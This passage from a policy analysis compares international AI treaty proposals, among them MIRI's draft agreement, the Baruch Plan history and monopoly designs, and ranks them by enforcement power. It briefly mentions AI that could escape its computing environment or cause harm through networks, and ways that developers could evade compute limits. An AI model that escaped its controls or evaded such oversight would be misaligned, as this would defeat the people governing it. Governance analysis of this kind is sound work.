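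These controls do not affect the 5,000 chips the state already owns. If members learned of the project, the council could ask for an explanation, but the state would have no duty to give one or to admit inspectors. Members would then impose trade sanctions, financial restrictions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council. If the project continued, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of the chips and military strikes on the data centre. Sanctions rarely work within 58 days, and the draft lets members skip them in an emergency, so members might use force early.

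The draft limits such attacks. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition confirms that the work has ended, and it may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as a provocation, but non-parties have made no such promise.

The draft allows members to use force only against attempts to develop or deploy superintelligence, but its definitions count any unauthorised run above the limits as such an attempt. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so a university could afford one. Bombing a university for this would surely be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

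### A member that leaves

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. During that year it must hand its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a holder approved by the council, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, members may treat it like any other non-party, including by attacking a forbidden project. These rules are meant to stop a state from buying chips as a member and then leaving with them.

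The rule might work for a small state. For the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, it would mean scrapping or giving away an entire industry. A government ready to break with China over superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its compute first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. For example, the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut them down, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

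They also considered destroying existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to respond. They decided against this because it would end the safe use of existing models, and because they expect inspections and a willingness to use force to be enough.

### Why partial membership might be enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI adds that non-parties can do damage without building superintelligence, by hosting researchers who want to avoid the rules, finding ways to train models with less compute, and undercutting companies that have to comply.

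Even so, MIRI argues that the coalition needs only the countries that own many chips and those that control the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Outsiders could then neither buy AI chips nor make competitive ones, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would ban AI services from outsiders and forbid their own citizens to help with prohibited research abroad. They would also pay former AI researchers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring.

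This argument is convincing for countries that have few chips and depend on trade. But wear will not necessarily reduce what the others can do. Suppose that a fraction *f* of an outsider's chips fails each year, while better methods make the remaining chips *a* times as productive. The outsider's effective capacity then shrinks only if

(1 − *f*) × *a* < 1.

If a fifth of the chips fail each year, *a* has to stay below 1.25. Scher and colleagues estimate that it is currently about 3, and MIRI's later estimate is much higher. Restrictions on research would slow improvement, but members could enforce them only indirectly in a country that had not joined. MIRI accepts that progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel its advantage in chips, though it expects that this would take many years for a state with little compute.

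MIRI also wants at least as many states to join as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Its argument therefore applies to a world with a few holdouts, and is much less reassuring about a world split into rival blocs.

Whether the coalition forms depends on how much the two leading governments fear AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to the alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. In its scenario, one government is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Enemies do cooperate against a common threat, but the wartime allies were fighting an army that had already invaded one of them, and their alliance lasted about four years. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear, though it expects this to change.

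MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a gradual path. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting limits. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but they have not agreed to notify each other of training runs.

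### Rule by two states

Other members would have little say. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and it would choose which of them could attend its discussions. A French laboratory that wanted to train a language model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Both inspectors would come from countries whose companies compete with the laboratory.

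An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave other states much more power. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt. Every party would have one vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. A council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It would approve inspections by majority vote, so it could order one in the United States or China over that country's objection.

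Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who matters most in AI and can act quickly. They expect it to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but leave the choice of members to negotiation. They are probably right that neither Washington nor Beijing would let a majority of other states decide when to inspect its military sites. But the coalition would also need the Netherlands, which could refuse to sign without a seat. Including several such members would slow the council down, but would make it harder for the two largest powers to write rules that suited their own companies.

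Middle powers could also start an agreement without the superpowers. In a post on LessWrong, eva b outlines one in which they would use trade restrictions to press all other countries, including the superpowers, to accept verification rules like those in MIRI's draft. This would give middle powers more control over the rules, but trade restrictions have the least effect on great powers.

### How far the research bans reach

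Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limit last while better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

The bans would nevertheless be broad and hard to define. The draft leaves the exact boundary to the technical body, which could extend it to approaches unrelated to current AI. A ban on more efficient AI chips would affect an industry whose main companies employ about a million people, though only a small share of them do the critical research. The bans are intended to leave other sciences almost untouched, but may have to be "somewhat broad" within AI.

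The paper expects enforcement to concentrate on relatively few people. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are critical to progress. Tracking these people could stop a large project. It would be less effective against a handful of researchers trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers, and the paper acknowledges that such a group would be harder to notice.

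Tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored facilities could also help an authoritarian government. The authors recognise this danger but think unrestricted development is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

### Thresholds below existing models

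DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI did not consider the leading models of late 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, although they used far more compute than its draft would allow.

MIRI defends the low thresholds as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and better methods will have made a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more powerful by the time a treaty takes effect. MIRI even describes its limit as a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence.

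The low thresholds make the treaty harder to enforce, though. MIRI admits that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but argues that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That estimate assumes higher efficiency than the 40% used earlier. Even at 40%, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need only 29 days. The limit would therefore bind law-abiding developers more reliably than determined cheats. It would still be useful because, as Scher and colleagues point out, most researchers want to obey the law.

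The thresholds apply only to training, which may be a bigger problem. In August 2025 the authors thought that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence. Once models can do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use them, which the authors expect to require more invasive measures. The draft's rules are therefore less likely to be enough the longer governments wait to adopt them.

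### Whether force would be lawful

The draft bases its protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a capability that might become dangerous later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

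Members cannot solve this problem by agreeing among themselves that such attacks are legitimate, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it and the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. The case for self-defence would be stronger against a project on the verge of superintelligence than against a first training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft treats both as attempts to build superintelligence.

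Scher and colleagues reply that the threat could be too fast and too large for a state to wait until it was attacked. They also think governments will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, so stating the conditions openly is better because it strengthens deterrence and may prevent abuse. They cite the Stuxnet attack, the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These cases show that governments use force in this way, but not that it is legal.

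The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, and the draft includes an appeal to it among the steps before an attack. Russia, France and Britain could each veto the request, although none of them has a seat on the coalition's own council. Giving them seats might make their support more likely but also slow the coalition's decisions.

### No clear way to end the halt

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) over several years and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and propose no test for whether the conditions had been met. Members would review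 the agreement every three years, but only the council could change it, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do much of the alignment research. The draft treaty would hold back the more capable models this would require. The authors answer that early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem, and that building more capable ones would bring back the danger the halt is meant to avoid. They want to prepare for a halt lasting decades because governments could still choose to end it earlier.

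Ending the halt earlier would be difficult in practice if one government expected to lose the race that followed, because it could reject every safety case without losing its veto. A long halt also has risks, because a secret project would have more time to succeed. According to the proposal, leaders may one day have to compare that risk with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

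## International monopoly and world authority

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans almost everyone from doing the most dangerous AI work. Central operation, the last of the six enforcement powers, would instead reserve that work for one international body. American officials proposed this arrangement for atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that outlawing bombs and relying on inspectors to find violations would fail if every country remained free to develop atomic energy.

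Peaceful and military work share most of the steps from the mine to the bomb, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments. They would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought that an inspectorate that did no research would fall behind, because inspectors can't look for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. Above all, countries competing in dangerous work would suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

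The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material in quantity. Countries could still do most kinds of research, use radioactive materials in medicine and run certain reactors under licence. The authority would supply fuel already treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants considered an activity safe only if it could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended.

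Inspection then becomes much simpler, because any uranium mine opened by anyone else is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. The authority would still survey the world for uranium, but Barnard and colleagues expected it to need little other large-scale inspection.

The authority would have almost no force of its own, and UN guards could not stop a country from seizing the plants on its territory. It would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize similar ones in response. This safeguard protects the great powers by leaving each of them able to build bombs if the plan collapses.

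The plan also depended on the fact that bombs required uranium, which was found in rich deposits in only a few places. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch added swift penalties for violations and insisted that no great power could veto them. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized an authority plant might need only 12 months to build a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

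*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) treats the dispute over the veto as irrelevant. Henry Wallace, then US Commerce Secretary, had pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war. Abolishing the veto would not have made them more willing to fight.

The order of the steps mattered more, because the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium early on, while the United States could keep its bombs until the controls worked. Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and its research, and had to show both first.

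The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones. That autumn Stalin also approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

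Zaidi and Dafoe identify many reasons the Baruch Plan failed, so better negotiators would probably not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country, even though the plan limited inspection to little more than a search for uranium. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in 1949.

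### Proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree or which rules would enforce the ban on other developers. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the consortium would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and that a global cap on compute would keep others from competing with it.

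A cap on everyone else does not make the consortium's own experiments safe, because a system that nobody knows how to control is dangerous whoever builds it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, addresses this by sorting AI into four levels of risk. States would leave low-risk AI alone and license riskier systems under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and not even the laboratory could develop extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures existed.

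*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an arrangement closer to a treaty than to a monopoly. In its first phase, countries would pass their own laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would ban AI that improves other AI or can escape its computing environment, and require licences for large models. National regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. International institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, would follow in the second phase to keep rivalry between states from destroying the arrangement. In the third phase, scientists would develop the foundations for powerful AI that stays under human control.

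The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general case for world authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear technology would have been a black ball if people could have caused a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. To survive such a discovery, states would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost any individual or small group from using it. If states themselves were the danger, the world would need effective global governance, a reliable way to stop even the most powerful of them. The argument is conditional, since nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom accepts that such powers could also serve a tyranny.

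| Proposal | What the body would own or run | What it would forbid | Who would enforce the ban | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | Uranium and thorium mines, plants for bomb material, research on atomic explosives | The same activities by anyone else | The authority would raise the alarm and governments would respond; Baruch added penalties without a veto | Other research, medical uses, licensed reactors |
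| MAGIC | The only advanced AI project | Advanced AI development by anyone else | Member states | Narrow AI |
| *A Narrow Path* | A joint research project | Superintelligence for 20 years | National regulators, later with international oversight | Licensed AI below the limits |
| Bostrom | Not specified | Any use of technology that would devastate civilisation | States against individuals; some global authority against states | Everything else |

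### Where *A Narrow Path* could fail

*A Narrow Path* relies from the start on national regulators independent enough to shut down a leading company. Critics who considered how the plan would work under Chinese politics expect problems, because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and enforce existing AI rules in selective, uneven campaigns.

Local officials could also obstruct enforcement. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brought investment and prestige to a province might get similar protection. The company could also train several models below the threshold and merge them into a more capable one.

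The critics suggest that the plan should ask for competent and verifiable regulators, even if they are not independent. The IAEA already inspects Chinese civilian nuclear facilities alongside national agencies that report to Party-led ministries. But this would not stop a government that wants to break the limit itself. *A Narrow Path* deals with that danger only in its second phase, after the first rules are in place. By then China may make enough of its own chips to lose little by leaving, and the United States could already leave without losing much.

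A regulator in any country would find it hard to shut down a project that its government considered vital. An international monopoly would avoid this problem because no government would have to police such a project at home. However, the monopoly would have to judge the safety of its own work.

### How a monopoly could reduce monitoring

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a cap on training. Under a cap, states and companies keep their computers, so someone has to check whether each large run is permitted. A monopoly would prohibit anyone else from having the capacity for such a run. The international body would control the supply of advanced chips and track where they went, while others could still write code and analyse data. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge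 that states might lose some sovereignty.

A monopoly would largely remove the task of stopping controlled chips from doing forbidden work. This would help, because many of the methods for that task are not ready. Enforcers would still have to control new chips and search for hidden ones.

The gain depends on what the body owns, though. Data centres use the same chips to run existing models and to train new ones. If companies kept their large data centres to serve customers and the monopoly covered only training, inspectors would again have to check what each one was doing. MAGIC could have this weakness, since its exclusive right covers developing AI, not owning chips. To avoid it, the body would have to own every cluster large enough to break the limit.

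This would be a much larger takeover than the one proposed in 1946. Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology then, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, whereas private companies develop most AI. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would have to give up their largest data centres.

A monopoly also has less of an advantage over a strict treaty than over a loose one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already prohibits undeclared clusters above the size limit, whatever they are used for, so a monopoly makes a difference mainly at declared sites.

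### When small sites are enough

The consultants' definition of a safe activity also works for computing. A cluster is safe if it is too small to break the limit whatever its owner wants. With the chip speed assumed earlier and two years as the longest worthwhile training run, the largest safe cluster has

number of H100s = threshold / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁷).

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to about 40,000 chips. The monopoly would own only data centres that draw more than about 40 megawatts, and owners of smaller ones could use them freely. For a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP the figure falls to 400 chips, and for 10²⁴ to 40. At these lower limits, the international body would have to take over computers in universities and ordinary companies, which would be far more intrusive than checking some of their training runs.

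The largest safe cluster also shrinks over time. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. If that requirement falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the largest safe cluster shrinks from 40,000 chips to 40 in three years. With the slower progress that Rahman expects under a strict treaty, it would still be about 12,000 chips. A monopoly therefore needs research restrictions almost as much as the treaty by Scher and colleagues does, unless it keeps taking over smaller sites.

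Owners might also link several small clusters, so limiting the size of each site would not be enough. The body would need to know who controlled each cluster and whether it was connected to others, which would bring back some of the monitoring that the monopoly was supposed to make unnecessary.

Emery-Xu and colleagues accept part of this. They call falling compute requirements a key caveat and say that the world would need some form of global verification if even modest AI helped rogue actors make biological weapons. Compute would then no longer resemble uranium, and control would face the difficulty that Barnard and colleagues feared with clay and iron. The argument for less monitoring holds while dangerous training requires very large data centres, but weakens as that requirement falls. A monopoly also does not make small hidden sites easier to detect.

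### Who would control the project

Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that a state or group of states could capture the international body and exclude everyone else from its benefits. They expect countries of the Global South to be especially distrustful. One remedy would be to make training impossible without cryptographic keys held by several major powers, so that each had to consent to every run. But a model can still be used after training ends, so using it would probably have to require their keys as well.

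They also suggest building the project's data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if the others took control. This threat of sabotage might deter a takeover, but a government could also use it to demand favours or stop work it disliked.

Another argument is that an international scientific body would have no armed forces to dominate anyone with. That argument was more reassuring in 1946, when a bomb was useless without an aircraft to deliver it, than it is now, because a sufficiently capable AI system might do serious damage through computer networks alone.

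The country that hosted the project could seize it. Baruch thought a country would need about a year to build a bomb using a seized plant, but a host that seized an AI data centre might be able to use the finished model the same day. Spreading copies of the model among several countries, as the 1946 plan proposed for nuclear plants, would preserve a balance between them but give thieves more places to steal from.

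### Theft and accidents

Theft of the model would end the monopoly, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The closed buildings and isolated network proposed in *Taking control* would help prevent theft, but an international staff would add to the risk. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that such a project could be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved, but harder to protect than a purely American project because more countries would take part. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project even though the United States ran it with only a few close allies.

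Critics also worry that a single project would be a single point of failure. That risk has to be compared with the combined risk from several competing projects. If five companies were racing and each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A monopoly would then be safer as long as its own risk was below 14%, and without competitors it could work more slowly.

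Forethought warns that an international project might be bureaucratic and that incompetence could lead to disaster. Outsiders might also lack the knowledge to notice a mistake. Barnard and colleagues saw this problem and wanted experts from outside the authority to take part in its dangerous work. Doing the same for AI would improve the chance of catching errors, but each additional expert could leak the model.

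### Whether the great powers would join

An international monopoly requires the leading country to give up its lead. In 1946 Acheson's committee estimated that sharing the information needed for the first negotiations might let a rival that could otherwise build a bomb in five years do so up to a year sooner. The United States could perhaps accept that loss. By one estimate, its lead over China in AI was only about six months in 2025, so sharing a similar amount of knowledge could eliminate the lead before the international body started work.

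Governments could start with a smaller group. Forethought tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, which it considers more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. But it expects such a coalition to have less legitimacy and to be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the United States and the European Union might pool their resources and get so far ahead that even other great powers stopped trying to catch up. China might try to sabotage the project first, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect, and would have little reason to trust a monopoly controlled by its rivals.

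ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even for the good of humanity, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests instead that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Nuclear history supports this to some extent. Governments accepted the IAEA, founded in 1957, which still inspects the world's dangerous plants but has never owned them. They accepted it partly because it left the great powers' arsenals alone. An AI limit that bound the United States and China could not make the same exception.

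## AI treaty proposals ranked by the enforcement powers they require

About twenty proposals lie between a voluntary promise by six American companies and an international monopoly on advanced AI. Their agencies, councils and committees are hard to compare directly, so this section ranks the proposals by what each would let somebody do to a jurisdiction that broke the limit.

### The ranking rule

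This section ranks each proposal by the strongest enforcement power it relies on against another jurisdiction. The six powers, from weakest to strongest, are reporting, inspection, supply denial, economic penalties, forcible disablement and central operation. A government's power over its own companies does not count, because nearly every proposal assumes it and because it cannot stop a foreign project. The ranking also ignores who holds the power, so a treaty that allows each member to bomb a data centre ranks as high as one that gives an international agency the same right.

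Proposals are ranked by the enforcement powers they provide for, which may be much weaker than those needed to enforce their limits. A treaty could ban superintelligence and still rank near the bottom if it only required members to submit reports.

### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*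 that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor may be able to confirm only that a company follows rules it wrote itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions open. The accord sets no AI limit and does not involve foreign governments. It could still help a later treaty by giving auditors experience inside the companies that inspectors would have to visit.

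Two months later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit without an enforcer. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

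perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A limit on ability would cover models that become dangerous with too little training to reach a compute threshold. But applying it requires testing the model, and outsiders cannot measure the perplexity of a model they do not know exists, although they can count chips without the developer's help.

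Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is an agreement among governments that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a commitment that humans always keep control of AI. The independent checks could become inspections if governments agreed to admit the checkers. That seems unlikely soon, since Trump had spoken against global AI rules while in Shenzhen less than two weeks before the announcement.

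The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding but does not restrict training. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. They report on their measures to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports but cannot penalize a party. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, so it would not cover a military training project.

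### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

A draft treaty from 2023 bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues chose two years later. It covers military and civilian systems and forbids human-level AI regardless of how much compute it takes. Its only immediate enforcement power is reporting, which requires states to declare their large concentrations of advanced chips and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. States also promise to negotiate in good faith over inspections and an international agency.

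The Security Council could authorise stronger action, but the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself. A state can also leave with six months' notice and keep its chips, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable its chips.

The 2023 treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. That makes it easy to start but gives larger states no assurance that their rivals will join.

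Its lower threshold is very demanding. Anyone who develops a system above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 performs 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, so governments would have to supervise people with one chip, even though the treaty requires declarations only for large concentrations of chips.

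The definition of FLOP has the opposite problem. The draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the ban would not cover most of the training it is meant to stop. The parties could correct this at one of their annual conferences.

### Stopping only when the risk is too high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would agree in advance to accept a halt without starting one immediately. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine models, information security and companies' risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

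This treaty may be easier to sign than a ban, because a government that expects AI to be safe also expects never to have to pause. The difficulty comes when the institutes disagree. Each belongs to a government, and an institute whose country's developers are in the lead may find the evidence of danger less convincing than its rivals do. The network also has the authority to order a pause but not the ability to impose one. If a government ignored the order, the others would know but would need some further power to stop it. The treaty therefore ranks at the inspection level.

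### Limits built into chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. Some of the controls would be part of the chips themselves:

- A FLOP cap would set a ceiling on the computation that the hardware allows.
- Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence, which the chip could check without an internet connection.
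- A fixed set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, permanent group of other chips.

Fixed sets would make a ban easier to enforce because nobody would have to examine what the chips were running. A set of 400 H100s needs about two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, by the formula for safe clusters in the previous section, so an evader would have to link many sets over slower connections. The method would not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist unless their owners replaced or modified them.

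Governments would also register chips, track their ownership, verify buyers' identities, restrict exports and limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation, in which the state writes the rules, withholds tax from wages before workers receive them and audits returns later. Their examples of punishment are fines for data centres and the seizure of illegal chips. A national regulator can do both at home, but the proposal relies on export and production controls to reach a state that refuses to join, so it ranks at supply denial.

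Their threshold could also fall as algorithms improve. Experts would give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a new model matched an earlier one with less compute. If the new model needed a third as much, for example, they might lower a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that current tests are imprecise, and they want a large safety margin.

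Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies even more on hardware in *Keep the Future Human*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre's measures include chip registries, licences for developers, approval before training, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, limits on the connections between chips, and kill-switches. They do not include on-site inspectors or export controls. These measures would intrude less on companies than inspectors would, but they could not constrain a state that never accepted the kill-switches.

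### Designs by lawyers

Legal scholars wrote several of the most recent proposals. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that international efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology leaders' own warnings. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China.

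Whether that is true depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth -10. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any race also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth -200 to each side, or -20 on average.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −30 |
| Race | −10 | −20 |

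A government does better by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If the risk of disaster were below 5%, racing would be better whatever the other side did.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes restraint depend on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. This proposal ranks at the inspection level, and in the example, inspection is meant to raise each side's confidence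 above 50%.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that China would accept any deal that left it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Throttling chip supplies would be supply denial, and throttling trade more broadly would be an economic penalty. In either case, one of the two parties to the deal would hold the enforcement power. China could respond in kind, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth metals. The threat might lead both governments to negotiate, but they would still need a way to verify compliance with any agreement.

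An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, considers how to give more authority to WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. It calls treaty authority indispensable to credible enforcement and suggests a framework convention, with protocols that add obligations as governments agree on them. The ozone agreements developed this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not limit any chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added limits and trade restrictions two years later.

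### A treaty among middle powers

The treaty eva b outlines would start with middle powers, countries that have neither the leading AI companies nor the largest armies. Its members would pressure other countries through trade restrictions, so it ranks at the level of economic penalties, above any design based only on chips.

Yet a weaker enforcement power on the scale might work better for these countries, because trade restrictions have little effect on great powers. Members that make lithography machines, advanced chips or memory could withhold what American companies need to expand, which would directly slow the activity the treaty is meant to limit. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

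### The ranking

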